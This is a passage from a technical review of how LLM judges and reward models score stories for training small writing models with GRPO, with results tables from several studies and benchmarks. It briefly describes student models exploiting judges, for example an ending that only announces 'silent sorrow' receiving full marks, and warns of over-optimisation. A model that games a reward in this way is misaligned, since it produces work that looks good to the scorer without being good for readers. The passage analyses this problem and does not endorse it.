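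| D | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | −1.52 | 1 | −0.58 |

When the reward is the sum of the rubric scores, the student learns most from story A, which is missing part of its plot. Using the lowest score instead teaches it to avoid A as strongly as D, which fails at everything.

Using the lowest criterion score as the reward stops a student from neglecting one criterion while scoring well on the others, but it produces more ties. Three criteria scored from 1 to 3 have seven possible sums but only three possible minimums. If all of a student's stories fail on completeness, the student gets no credit for making them more logical. A weak student may therefore need the sum to make any progress, while a stronger one can learn from the minimum.

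### One student, five rewards

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO several times. Either Selene or Prometheus was the teacher, and the reward was either the overall score or the narrativity score. They penalised endings that ran to more than three times the original length. Gemini took no part in the training, so it could serve as a held-out judge. It scored each student's endings for 1,871 new prompts:

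| Reward | Logical | Rational | Complete | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.74 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 2.08 |
| Prometheus, overall, 1–3 | 2.80 | 2.83 | 2.59 | 2.40 |
| Selene, overall, 1–3 | 1.82 | 2.08 | 2.78 | 1.76 |
| Prometheus, overall, 1–5 | 2.92 | 2.94 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Prometheus, narrativity | 2.66 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 2.06 |
| Selene, narrativity | 2.79 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.55 |
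| Human-written endings | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.81 |

Selene's overall score made the student worse, mostly in logic. That fits the annotation study, in which Selene's scores for logic were unrelated to people's. If a story's score doesn't fall when the story contradicts itself, training on that score can't teach the student to avoid contradictions. Yet the two teachers had looked almost equally good on overall quality, with a kappa of 0.20 when Selene was the fourth rater and 0.21 when Prometheus was. Agreement on the overall score didn't reveal Selene's weakness in logic, which had a large effect once a student trained on its scores.

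The five-point scale also did harm, at least by the main measure. Gemini scored this student's endings as more logical and more rational than the human ones, but the student's endings left out stages of the original story. Training raised the average of the three criteria from 2.55 to 2.64 but lowered the average lowest score from 2.08 to 2.02, so whether it worked depends on how one combines the scores. The researchers didn't explain why the finer scale had this effect and reported no repeat runs that would show how much of it was due to chance.

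Selene's narrativity score was the best reward, although it does not cover logic. It was also the best for the other two students, raising the lowest score from 1.94 to 2.52 for Qwen and from 2.22 to 2.43 for Olmo. Asking for a disruption, a response and an outcome probably pushes a student to connect events, which the other criteria also reward.

However, the stages can make the story worse. After the crash that killed everyone on board, the Qwen student trained on narrativity wrote, "Miraculously, Kimmy survived and was rescued." Gemini gave this version 5 for narrativity and 1 for logic. The Olmo student finished its version with "The story closed with silent sorrow" instead of narrating an ending. Gemini gave that version full marks on every criterion.

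All the scores in the table come from Gemini, a third language model. Gemini agreed reasonably well with the annotators, but that agreement was measured on stories from before the training. In one small human check after the training, a fourth team member read pairs of endings for 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which. In each pair, one ending came from the Llama student trained on narrativity and the other from a Llama student that had imitated human endings. The reader preferred the narrativity student's ending in 72% of cases. This is decent evidence that the reward worked better than imitation, at least for one reader on the research team. No human reader compared the students trained on different rewards with each other, so the ranking of the five rewards depends on Gemini alone.

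### Accuracy and spread

A judge's agreement with readers doesn't by itself determine how well a student learns from its scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one theoretical reason, which is that a reward also has to spread its scores out.

They define accuracy as the share of pairs of texts that a reward model puts in the right order. Only the order counts. A model that scores four stories 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 is exactly as accurate as one that scores them 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The second quantity they consider is reward variance, which depends on how far apart the scores are:

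variance = ½ × average of (reward of one text − reward of another)²

Both texts are ones that the student writes for the same prompt.

Training shifts probability between the texts that the student is likely to write. If those texts all earn nearly the same reward, no shift changes the average reward much, so the gradient, which determines how the algorithm adjusts the weights, is close to zero. Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance also limits how fast the gradient can change, so a small gradient can't grow quickly during training. The time needed to raise the reward by a given amount therefore grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The same limit applies to true quality, which can't improve while the student is hardly changing.

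They proved two consequences of this for a simplified student with a separate adjustable setting for every possible text. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if the text it singles out happens to be good. The best reward model for one student may also work poorly for another, because a reward that separates the first student's texts may give all of the second student's the same score. Something like this happened to Mayer Martins and colleagues' 20M student, whose stories nearly all scored close to 0.

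Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a student with 2.8 billion parameters that answered general chat prompts. Instead of paying people, they let a strong existing reward model stand in for human preferences and called its scores the true reward. They then trained five weaker reward models. These differed in how much of their training data came from the student itself and how much from other models. A sixth was a copy of the true reward with the scores squeezed together and their order unchanged. The table shows three of the five, the squeezed copy and the true reward:

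| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the student's texts | Accuracy on other models' texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the student's texts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' texts | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed copy made no ranking errors, yet it improved the student much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. The gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the student's texts. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful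 of reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so their exact size means little.

Of the five trained reward models, the one in the third row of the table was the most accurate on other models' texts and the least accurate on the student's own. Razin and colleagues found that training with reward models of this type worked poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. A judge's accuracy on stories by other writers is therefore a weak guide for choosing one to score the student's.

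Their result covers only how fast the model improves early in training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models, and it could even fall. In another experiment with four publicly available reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that reward model's scores the most, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match. Multiplying all the scores by a constant didn't help, because it amplifies the noise along with the variance.

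The theory applies to GRPO with a qualification. Razin and colleagues mostly used RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each text's score with the average score of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide, which rescales any nonzero spread to the same size. If a judge gives whole-number scores, low variance therefore harms training mainly when texts tie.

The Llama results give this account only mixed support. When Prometheus scored narrativity on the 200 annotated stories, it gave every human ending a 5 and Qwen's endings an average of 4.88. Selene's averages were 3.62 and 3.42, which left much more room for differences, and its narrativity score did produce the better student. But Selene also agreed better with the annotators on narrativity, so accuracy could explain the result just as well. On the overall score, Prometheus's averages were again closer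 to the top of the scale, but it was the better teacher. Neither comparison varied the spread while holding accuracy fixed. The results do confirm that overall agreement with readers is not enough to pick a teacher.

### A prompted judge against a trained reward model

*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* compares a prompted judge with a trained reward model on the same student. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote Chinese greetings for occasions such as New Year or buying a car. Greetings are much shorter than stories and have no plot, so the results may not carry over to stories.

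To train the reward model, the researchers needed pairs of better and worse greetings. They had a group of prompted models produce the verdicts:

1. One model looked up similar greetings that had been popular online.
2. A second listed the strengths of the new greeting, and a third listed its weaknesses.
3. A fourth weighed both lists and gave a verdict.
4. A fifth reviewed the verdict and could overturn it.

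From 10,000 requests, this procedure yielded 7,896 pairs.

The prompted judge was simpler to run but took some preparation. One model wrote bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, and another tried to catch them. Whenever either model failed, the researchers' procedure revised that model's instructions. It also corrected the judge using greetings of known quality. The resulting prompt had ten principles, such as sincerity, originality and fit with the occasion. The judge returned 1 for an excellent greeting and 0 for anything else.

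The researchers tested both procedures on 2,000 greetings, half popular with users and half unpopular, as measured by clicks and copying. The group of models was right 87.6% of the time and the single judge 85.5%. Most of the judge's errors came from accepting unpopular greetings. It accepted about 27% of them and rejected 2% of the popular ones.

After training, 22 native speakers who worked separately from the research team assessed the students' greetings. They scored language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content from 1 to 3, and a greeting passed if its weighted average was at least 2. Language and creativity counted for 30% each, so a greeting that scored 1 for creativity could still pass if it scored 3 for language and 2 for everything else.

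| Student | Passed, common occasions | Passed, other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Imitation of examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Judge's reward only | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Imitation, then judge's reward | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Imitation, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |

The researchers conclude that the prompted judge trains the student better than the reward model does. Training with the judge produced the best student and worked without any examples to imitate, whereas training with the reward model alone failed to converge. But when both methods started from the student that had already learned by imitation, the reward model was ahead by 1.6 points on common occasions and 1.0 on others. These gaps are small, and imitation alone had already produced most of the improvement. The main argument for the prompted judge is that it needs less preparation.

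Oddly, the judge's reward was less effective when the student had first learned from examples. Ties could be the reason, since a group teaches the student nothing when all its greetings get the same score. On common occasions, the judge passed 56% of the untrained student's greetings and 92.6% of those by the student that had learned from examples. If each greeting passed independently at these rates, about 1% of the untrained student's groups of eight would be tied, compared with 54% of the other student's. The researchers didn't report how many groups were tied, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the argument by Razin and colleagues that a reward that works well for one student can work poorly for another.

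### A reward model that reasons before it chooses

A trained reward model usually returns only a number. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes an analysis of two stories before picking the better one. Their story writer has 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the students discussed above, but the reward design would work for a smaller student too.

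The researchers started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, for which professional screenwriters had marked the better one without giving reasons. To supply the reasons, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair twice, once in each order, because language models often favour a text for its position. They kept an analysis only if Gemini picked the screenwriter's choice both times, which left about 1,400 pairs. They trained the reward model to imitate these analyses, then used GRPO to train it on the remaining pairs, with a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. To get more data for this second stage, they added pairs on which several large models agreed in both orders.

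On 500 new pairs, they measured how often each model chose the same story as the screenwriters:

| Model | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Reasoning reward model, 32 billion parameters | 68.3% |
| Reasoning reward model, 7 billion parameters | 64.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, prompted | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 60.0% |
| Ordinary reward model, 32 billion parameters | 54.1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary reward model had learned almost nothing about the screenwriters' taste. Even the best model chose differently from them in almost a third of the pairs, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.37. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained on expert choices did better than two much more capable commercial models that had only a prompt, which is encouraging for anyone training a small student.

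To turn choices between two stories into a reward for each story in a group, Li and colleagues pick one story at random as a reference and compare the others with it. A story gets +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 if not, and the reference itself gets 0. This solves the problem of ties, since a group can never be entirely tied, but it does so in an odd way. If the reference is the best of eight stories, the others all get −1, and the usual GRPO formula gives the reference an advantage of +2.65. If it is the worst, its advantage is −2.65. The reward model has to pick a winner even when two stories are equally good, so some of these large advantages will be noise.

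People then compared the trained writer's stories with other models' stories on 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained writer's story in 72.4% of comparisons with the same model before reinforcement learning and the earlier model's in 17.5%, with ties in the rest. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained writer won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%. These are the strongest human results for any reward in this section, although Li and colleagues didn't report how often the evaluators agreed with one another.

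The researchers also trained a version of the writer that differed only in using the ordinary reward model, and people preferred the full version in 62.7% of comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the detailed feedback and explicit reasoning. However, the writer receives only +1, 0 or −1 for each story, not the analysis, so the reasoning can help only by making the choices more accurate. Since the ordinary reward model was barely better than guessing, almost any reward model that could partly predict the screenwriters' preferences should have beaten it. A fairer test would train the same writer on the choices of a prompted judge such as Claude 4 Sonnet, which agreed with the screenwriters nearly as often as the small reasoning model did.

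## Testing a judge on a story-evaluation benchmark

To choose a judge, researchers can rate stories themselves, as in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, or save that work by using a benchmark of stories that people have already rated. Mayer Martins and colleagues suggested one such benchmark, OpenMEVA, for validating their teacher. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built it to compare automatic metrics, which are formulas or models that score a text. They didn't test prompted judges, but the benchmark works for any method that gives a story a numerical score.

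The benchmark has two parts. The first contains machine-written stories with human ratings, and the second contains human-written stories that the researchers altered in one respect at a time.

### Two thousand stories and their raters

The machine-written stories come from five generators, ranging from an older type of neural network to two versions of GPT-2. Guan and colleagues trained them on two collections. ROCStories contains everyday stories of five sentences, and WritingPrompts contains longer, freer stories, which the researchers cut to about 250 words. Each generator then continued 200 openings from each collection, for a total of 1,000 short stories and 1,000 longer ones.

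Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated the stories from 1 to 5. They saw seven at a time: one by each generator, one by a person and one that the researchers had deliberately damaged. If a worker gave the human story less than 4 or the damaged one more than 2, the researchers threw out all seven ratings. This removed 38.7% of the sets for the short stories and 75.4% for the longer ones. The researchers collected ratings until every machine-written story had five valid ones, then averaged them.

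The workers rated only overall quality. They were instructed to deduct points for repetitive plots, unrelated events, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes, so that their standards would be similar. In one example, a story loses two points for conflicting logic because the narrator buys her father a watermelon and he "finally asked me to be his girlfriend".

Guan and colleagues measured agreement among the workers with Krippendorff's alpha:

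alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement among the screened raters was 0.77 for the short stories and 0.71 for the longer ones. By the usual guideline, values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Ordinary readers would probably agree less, because the screening removed anyone who disliked the human story, including careful readers with different tastes. Cutting stories at 250 words may have made this problem worse for the longer ones, since many of the human stories would have lost their endings.

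### Three levels of agreement

A judge can agree with these ratings at three levels. System-level agreement compares each generator's average score with its average rating. Story-level agreement is the correlation between scores and ratings across all the stories, and within-model agreement is the same correlation across a single generator's stories.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Two models write three stories each:

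| Model | Readers' ratings | Judge's scores | Average rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Strong model | 3, 4, 5 | 8, 7, 6 | 4 | 7 |

The judge correctly prefers the strong model, and its correlation with readers over all six stories is 0.54. But within each model the correlation is −1, because the judge ranks the stories in the reverse of the readers' order, so a student trained on its scores would learn to write worse.

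The real metrics of 2021 showed a milder version of this problem. The best of them was UNION, a model trained to tell human-written stories from damaged copies. Another fairly good one was perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. Guan and colleagues computed it with GPT-2 after further training on each collection, and counted lower perplexity as better. These are the correlations with the human ratings:

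| Stories by | UNION, short stories | Perplexity, short stories | UNION, longer stories | Perplexity, longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five generators | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Plan&Write | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Fusion | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 with added knowledge | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

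On short stories, UNION's scores have a correlation of 0.41 with the ratings overall, but an average of 0.19 among stories from the same generator. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves, UNION ranks about 63% of pairs correctly at a correlation of 0.41 and about 56% at 0.19, compared with 50% for guessing.

Part of the drop would occur even with a perfect judge. One generator's stories differ less in quality than the stories of all five, so the raters' inconsistency accounts for more of the variation in the ratings and lowers the correlation. The correlations for individual generators are also imprecise. With 200 stories per generator, a correlation of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.28, so most of the differences between generators in the table could be due to chance.

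Matching average ratings across many stories is easier for a metric than scoring single stories. Guan and colleagues sorted the 1,000 stories in each collection by rating, formed 80 overlapping sets of 200, and compared every set with every other. When a metric's average rose significantly, the average rating usually did too. However, the average rating could improve significantly while the metric hardly moved or fell slightly. Sorting by rating produced sets that differ widely in quality, which makes the comparison easier than detecting a modest gain from training.

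None of the three levels quite matches the comparison in GRPO, which is between stories that one model wrote for the same opening. OpenMEVA has only one story per model for each opening, so within-model agreement is measured across stories with different openings, some of which may be easier to continue than others.

*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024), which also tests judges on stories, doesn't measure agreement within groups of stories written for the same prompt, on the grounds that such stories, unlike translations of the same sentence, don't have to resemble one another. This is reasonable for comparing judges in general, but a teacher in GRPO has to compare stories written for the same prompt, however different they are.

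### Later tests with LLM judges

The 2021 results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how poor the older metrics were. BLEU, which counts the word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference, correlated at −0.02 with the ratings of the short stories.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, tested ChatGPT on the short stories with four prompts. Two of the prompts also gave it the human-written version as a reference. The first column of figures below is the average correlation among the five stories for the same opening, and the second is the correlation over all stories:

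| Prompt | Same opening | All short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 100 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| One to five stars | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Score from 0 to 100, with reference | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| One to five stars, with reference | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had clearly beaten earlier metrics, with perplexity second, but they didn't include UNION in the comparison. UNION scored 0.41 on the same stories, higher than ChatGPT did with either prompt that contained a reference. Changing the prompt's wording made about as much difference as switching between UNION and ChatGPT. A good result with one judge prompt is therefore little evidence of how well another will do, even with the same model.

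ChatGPT did better at judging stories with the same opening than at judging all stories together, the reverse of what Landesberg found for chatbot answers. This is probably because the five stories for each opening come from five generators of different quality, so ChatGPT could do much better by recognising the weaker generators' work. In training, all the stories come from one student model, so this advantage disappears.

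Smaller judges have done much worse. *EvolvR* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested several on all 2,000 stories. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is close in size to Mayer Martins and colleagues' teacher, had a correlation of 0.11 with prompting alone. Four open judges built for grading text reached between 0.15 and 0.19. The paper's own judge, trained to compare two stories and explain its scores, reached 0.21, compared with 0.62 on HANNA, the collection of rated stories it was trained on.

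Wang, Hou and colleagues attribute the low figures to OpenMEVA's single rating of overall quality. Their judge scores six criteria, including empathy and surprise, and they averaged these scores. This may explain part of the result, since a story that becomes incoherent after two sentences can still be surprising. It can't explain all of it, because ChatGPT reached 0.49 on half of the same data with the same kind of rating. Unfamiliar stories are probably another cause, since UNION's correlation also fell to between 0.21 and 0.23 when Guan and colleagues trained it on one collection and tested it on the other.

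The survey *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024) is more favourable to open judges. Based on a comparison of metrics on OpenMEVA's short stories, it suggests UNION and two open judges, TigerScore and Auto-J, as cheaper alternatives to ChatGPT with reproducible results. But TigerScore and Auto-J reached only 0.17 and 0.19 in the test by Wang, Hou and colleagues, which included the longer stories. It therefore makes sense to test a judge on longer stories before choosing it to score them.

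All of these results for LLM judges come from comparing stories by different generators. They don't include the correlation within each generator's stories, which matters for a judge used as a teacher and can be calculated from the existing ratings.

### Stories damaged on purpose

A correlation with overall quality doesn't show which faults a judge notices. The second part of OpenMEVA therefore uses human-written stories with a single kind of damage. In these discrimination tests, the metric should score intact stories above damaged ones. The last column gives the highest correlation that any of the 2021 metrics reached between its scores and the labels "intact" and "damaged" on short stories:

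| Kind of incoherence | How the researchers created it | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | Repeat a phrase or a sentence | 0.55 |
| Repeated meaning | Add a paraphrase of a sentence | 0.56 |
| Character behaviour | Swap subject and object, or change a pronoun | 0.36 |
| Common sense | Replace things with related ones, such as Halloween with Christmas | 0.42 |
| Consistency | Add or remove a negation, or use an antonym | 0.17 |
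| Relatedness | Replace nouns, verbs or a whole sentence at random | 0.20 |
| Cause and effect | Reverse them, or change a word such as "because" | 0.16 |
| Order in time | Swap two events, or change "after" to "before" | 0.20 |

The metrics detected repetition and odd combinations of things, but mostly missed contradictions and events in the wrong order. UNION's good results on repetition are less impressive than they look, because its training examples included stories damaged in the same way. The correlations in different rows are also hard to compare exactly, because they depend on the balance between intact and damaged stories. The consistency test used 455 intact and 3,666 damaged stories, while the test of repeated words used 4,736 intact and 4,049 damaged ones.

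Some of the changes meant to damage the stories don't damage them. In one of the researchers' examples, changing "after" to "before" produces "before eating one bite I was not hungry", which makes sense. They used an automatic classifier to filter out ungrammatical stories, but it can't detect a change that leaves the story coherent. A judge that doesn't penalize some of the altered stories may therefore be right.

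Newer language models are sensitive to incoherence at some level. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) compared the probability that models assigned to the same sentence in a coherent and an incoherent story, and reports that every model assigned it a lower probability, on average, in the incoherent one. But when a model is prompted to judge a story, the score it gives may not reflect that difference.

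OpenMEVA also has invariance tests, which change a story in ways that shouldn't affect its score. The researchers replaced words with synonyms, paraphrased sentences, deleted inessential punctuation, changed "I'll" to "I will" or the reverse, and added typos to fewer than 2% of the words. UNION's scores were little affected by the contractions but strongly affected by the typos. Their correlation with whether a short human-written story was free of the added typos was 0.60, higher than their correlation with any of the eight kinds of incoherence. Guan and colleagues point out that a metric that always gives the same score would be perfectly robust but useless. The metric that did best on the invariance tests measured only how well a story fits its opening, and it had missed nearly all the damage in the discrimination tests.

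### Running a teacher prompt through the benchmark

The teacher prompt from the storytelling experiment could go through OpenMEVA in five steps.

1. **Prepare the stories.** The opening goes in the prompt's field for the story prompt, and the generator's text goes in the field for the student's story. The teacher's instructions mention a limit of about 80 words, which needs changing, because the short stories have about 40 words and the longer ones about 230. Guan and colleagues also replaced the names in the short stories with placeholders before training the generators. Any that remain should become ordinary names again, or the teacher may treat them as errors.

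2. **Score all 2,000 stories unchanged.** The three scores are then added up, as in the reward. Scoring a sample of stories several times shows how much the teacher's scores vary by chance. It's also worth counting ties, as Landesberg recommends for judges that have to select among answers.

3. **Correlate the totals with the human ratings.** This gives story-level agreement, which should be calculated separately for the short and the longer stories. The generators' averages give system-level agreement, but five averages are very few. Even a correlation of 0.85 between them would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

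4. **Repeat the correlation within each generator.** To get closer to the comparison in GRPO, one can also subtract the average for each opening and the average for each generator from every score, do the same with the ratings, and correlate what is left. This removes the advantage a judge gets from recognising an easy opening or a weak generator.

5. **Score the altered stories next to the originals.** Here the three criteria should stay separate, because the aim is to find out which of them changes.

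For the last step, the wording of the teacher's rubric suggests what should happen:

| Alteration | Readability | Coherence | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two events swapped | Same | Lower | Same |
| Negation added or removed | Same | Lower | Same |
| Pronoun changed to another person | Same or slightly lower | Lower | Same |
| Nouns and verbs replaced at random | Same or lower | Lower | Not higher |
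| A few typos | Slightly lower | Same | Same |

The results of an invariance test have to be read separately for each criterion. For example, the typos should lower a story's readability score, because the rubric deducts a point for minor errors, but they should not lower its coherence score.

Replacing nouns and verbs at random would also show whether the teacher tends to score nonsense highly for creativity, as it did with the 90M student's best story.

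A judge's scores for different criteria are likely to influence each other. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 ways to alter a text, each meant to affect one criterion and any broader criterion that includes it. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus on summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables, and found that all three confused criteria. In a preliminary test on news summaries, GPT-3.5's scores for different criteria were mostly much more closely correlated than the human scores were. Its scores for one criterion sometimes agreed better with human scores for a different criterion than with human scores for the same one. If a judge does this with stories, its scores for three criteria contain little more information than one score, and adding them up mostly counts the same impression three times.

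The whole test requires scoring fewer stories than training does. Steps 2 to 4 need 2,000 scored stories, and the discrimination tests contain about 52,000 damaged ones. The teacher scored several times as many stories to train a single student.

### How much a good result would prove

OpenMEVA suits a very small student better than most story collections do. Its generators date from the GPT-2 era, and their stories are full of the faults such a student has to overcome. Only 46 of the 1,000 short stories and 35 of the longer ones had an average rating above 4. A teacher with good within-model agreement on these stories could probably tell a bad story from a slightly better one, and most of a weak student's training consists of such comparisons.

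The same figures mean that OpenMEVA can't show whether a judge distinguishes good stories from excellent ones. Testing a judge for a student model with 7 or 8 billion parameters would require a benchmark with better stories. OpenMEVA also has a gap for weaker stories, because the four kinds of error in its instructions to raters all concern the plot. Mayer Martins and colleagues' student models also made frequent grammar errors and got their lowest marks for readability.

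The human ratings can't validate the readability, coherence and creativity scores separately, because the workers rated only overall quality. Mayer Martins and colleagues write that they follow Guan and colleagues in using these three criteria, but Guan and colleagues deliberately collected a single rating, because earlier research had found that people's ratings of different aspects were highly correlated even with careful instructions. The altered stories can show whether the coherence score responds to incoherence, but nothing in the benchmark shows whether stories with high creativity scores are creative.

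Another weakness is that OpenMEVA and the stories it builds on have been public for years, so a recent judge may have been trained on them. It could then rate an intact human story above the damaged version because the text is familiar, without detecting the damage. Using altered versions of newly written stories would avoid this, and Guan and colleagues published the software for making such alterations.

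A judge that does poorly on a benchmark can still be useful as a training reward. Wang, Hou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student with a reward that combined story length with scores from their judge, which had a correlation of only 0.21 on OpenMEVA. Four professional screenwriters then rated the student's stories on six criteria from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.46 to 3.59 after training, and the trained student won 64% of direct comparisons with the original. Coherence fell slightly, from 4.34 to 4.25. The student's prompts came from HANNA, where the judge agreed much better with people, so OpenMEVA was probably the wrong benchmark for predicting how well this judge would work as a reward.

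The most serious limitation of OpenMEVA, which it shares with any fixed set of stories, is that none of its generators learned from the scores of the judge being tested. Testing the judge on their stories therefore can't show which of the judge's errors a student model would learn to exploit.

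## How well judges agree with readers about stories

A judge that guesses at random picks the story readers prefer 50% of the time when there are two stories and 25% of the time when there are four. In published results, story judges range from these levels to agreeing with readers almost as often as two people agree with each other. Much of this range comes from how similar the compared stories are. When they are more alike, judges agree less with readers, and readers agree less with each other.

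### Ranking stories and ranking models

An early large test of LLM judges on fiction used HANNA, a collection of 1,056 short stories based on prompts from WritingPrompts. People wrote 96 of the stories, and older language models such as GPT-2 wrote the rest. Three readers rated each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria: relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity.

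In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel had ChatGPT and three open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters rate the same stories. They tried four prompts:

- a plain request for a rating
- a request for a rating and an explanation
- the same request with the detailed guidelines that the human raters had used
- a request for a rating and an explanation, with a human-written story for comparison

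They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which compares stories two at a time:

correlation = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

The best judge, a 13-billion-parameter model called Beluga, had an average Kendall correlation of 0.25 with readers' ratings across all stories when given the plain request. If we ignore ties, it ranked about 62% of story pairs in the same order as readers did. The other judges reached 0.16 to 0.20, and older metrics reached at most 0.18. Kendall's correlation is usually lower than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves, a Kendall correlation of 0.25 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.38.

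At system level, which compares only each story-writing model's average score, Beluga's agreement with readers was 0.70. A single human rater reached 0.73, so the judge ranked the models almost as well as a person did. But there were only about ten models, and they differed widely in quality. Statistical tests did not clearly separate Beluga from the older metrics, the best of which reached 0.57.

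Adding the guidelines to the request for an explained rating lowered the system-level correlation of all four judges, for example from 0.78 to 0.65 for Beluga and from 0.42 to 0.38 for ChatGPT. Story-level correlations tended to fall too. These judges are old, and newer ones may follow written criteria better. Still, a more detailed rubric isn't automatically better, so researchers have to test each version.

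### What Reddit's upvotes say

HANNA's raters were paid workers. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) instead used the choices of people who read stories for pleasure. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post stories in reply to a prompt, and other users upvote the ones they like. The researchers paired stories for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as better.

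Raw vote counts can mislead because an earlier story has more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the more popular story had appeared later. They also required at least 10 upvotes per story and a difference of at least 25%. The longer story had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training reward models and 2,480 for testing. The filters were worth the loss of data, since a reward model trained on nine times as many pairs without the posting-time rule levelled off at 65% accuracy.

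| Judge | Agreement with upvotes |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on LitBench, 8 billion parameters | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Corrected for chance, Claude's agreement with readers is 0.46 and Llama's is 0.16. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the most accurate one for each family of models, which gave the prompted judges some advantage. Some of those prompts had the judge predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, rather than choose the better-written one.

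The trained reward model in the table scores each story separately, so its score could serve directly as a reward. Another model, trained to read both stories and name the better one, did about as well, but its accuracy fell to 72% when it was also trained to write out its reasons first. Reasoning was associated with better results, however, in the reward model that matched screenwriters' choices 68% of the time. *UniCreative* (2026) also reports 80.7% for a trained judge that critiques two texts before choosing, compared with the same 73.1% for Claude.

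To find out what readers upvote, Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs. Winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while many losing ones felt dry or confusing. Some losing stories had grammar mistakes or were incoherent, but this wasn't typical. An automatic analysis linked upvotes to characters' inner thoughts, witty dialogue and stories that comment on themselves. Votes also depend on the author's reputation, the time of posting and the forum's tastes. LitBench therefore measures popularity among mostly competent stories and barely tests whether a judge can recognise basic fluency.

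The researchers then tried their reward model on new stories, in a set-up much closer to training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 people compared each pair without help from the model. They preferred the story the reward model had rated best 56.4% of the time.

Fein and colleagues say this confirms that the reward model works on machine-written stories. The evidence is weak because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. Perhaps Reddit users' preferences are a poor guide to machine-written fiction, or perhaps the readers' tastes differed so much that no ranking could have done much better. The reward model also did poorly on other writing benchmarks, which mostly compare edited drafts by language models. On four of the five, its accuracy was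 between 47% and 54%.

### Picking the best of four stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a benchmark for reward models. It contains 1,133 premises with four stories each, and the judge has to identify the best of the four. Large models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the stories, which average about 3,000 words.

Xia and colleagues sorted the premises into five groups by the criterion on which the best story most clearly beat the others. The figures under "Coherence", for example, show how often a model found the best story when coherence was that story's main advantage, not how accurately the model scores coherence.

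| Model | All | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance | Creativity | Characters |
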